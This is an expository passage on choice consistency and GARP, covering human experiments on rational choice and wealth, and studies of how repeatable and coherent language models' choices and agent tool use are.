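People differ in how well they do on these tests. Choi and colleagues gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts. Only one account would pay, with equal chances for each, and the exchange rate between the accounts varied from one choice to the next. The researchers calculated how closely each person's choices satisfied GARP.

People with higher incomes or more education were more consistent on average, and younger people were more consistent than older ones. Among those mainly responsible for their household's finances, a consistency score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, after the researchers adjusted for income, education, occupation and family circumstances. They interpret this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions. The association is striking for a short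 task about points, but it doesn't show that consistency caused the difference in wealth.

If consistency were a general trait, people who were consistent in one setting should also be consistent in others. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. Each customer's consistency was scored twice, once from two years of meat and vegetable purchases and once from 22 choices much like those in the Dutch experiment. The two scores were uncorrelated.

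In a second experiment with 302 other customers, Chen and colleagues found moderate correlations between choices about risk, food and sharing money. Within the supermarket, correlations between different kinds of food and different periods were generally low. They suggest that consistency may be several skills instead of one.

The supermarket scores may partly reflect the season, the time of day and discounts, all of which Chen and colleagues found to affect consistency there. If a customer wants more soup in winter, her purchases may violate GARP when the analysis leaves out the season, even though her tastes follow the same pattern every year.

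The scores also don't separate people well. Nitsch et al. (2022) found that measurements of individual rationality have only moderate to poor reliability by common standards. Their analysis suggests that this is because people's scores differ so little, not because the measurements contain large errors. Such small differences make it harder to find a correlation between settings, even if one exists. They also make a lower score on a single test weak evidence that one person is generally less consistent than another. So far, the evidence for stable attitudes to risk and waiting seems better than the evidence for a stable level of consistency.

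### Repeatability and coherence in language models

A language model can be consistent in the sense that it does the same thing whenever it gets the same task, or in the sense that its different choices fit together. If a model always picks A over B, B over C and C over A, its choices are repeatable but its preferences are circular. Picking at random between two equally good options isn't repeatable, but it doesn't violate any axiom of rational choice.

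Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured repeatability by having six models carry out 19 office tasks ten times each, using simulated tools such as a calendar and an email search. The tools always returned the same result for the same request, so any variation came from the models.

Yagubyan compared the order in which the models used the tools in different runs, scoring identical orders as 1. If one run uses three tools and another skips one of them, the pair scores 2/3. The average score was 0.87. The details the models entered into the tools, such as dates and search terms, matched less closely, averaging 0.69. The final written answers were identical less than 5% of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so we can't infer from these figures how repeatable today's best models are.

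The models completed 90.2% of runs correctly where the order of tools was most repeatable, compared with 61.2% where it was least repeatable. Variation in the details didn't predict failure. If a model writes the same date in different formats in two runs, the runs fail a strict test of repeatability, but the difference isn't evidence of what the model prefers.

Yagubyan also describes earlier work by Mehta and colleagues, who asked agents to answer questions by searching for information. Over ten attempts at the same question, the agents took between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions on average, and those that varied more tended to fail more.

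*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) studies coherence. It has a model state each choice in a single token (a word or part of a word) and estimates the model's preferences from the scores it gives the possible answers. It then checks these preferences for transitivity and five other properties. The models responded to the economic content of the options as textbook rational agents would. The paper distinguishes this from ignoring features that should make no economic difference, such as an option's label. A model that favours whichever option we call "A" may give a transitive ranking of one list and a different ranking when we change the labels.

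Because the models answer immediately, these are their preferences before reasoning, and they might choose differently after it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the results of such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using GARP to evaluate models without knowing the right answers, and applies it within each context. This could miss a change of preferences between contexts. In the fruit example, neither week's purchase violates GARP by itself, and the conflict appears only when we put the two together. To check whether a model keeps the same preferences from one prompt to another, we would have to test its choices from both prompts as one set.
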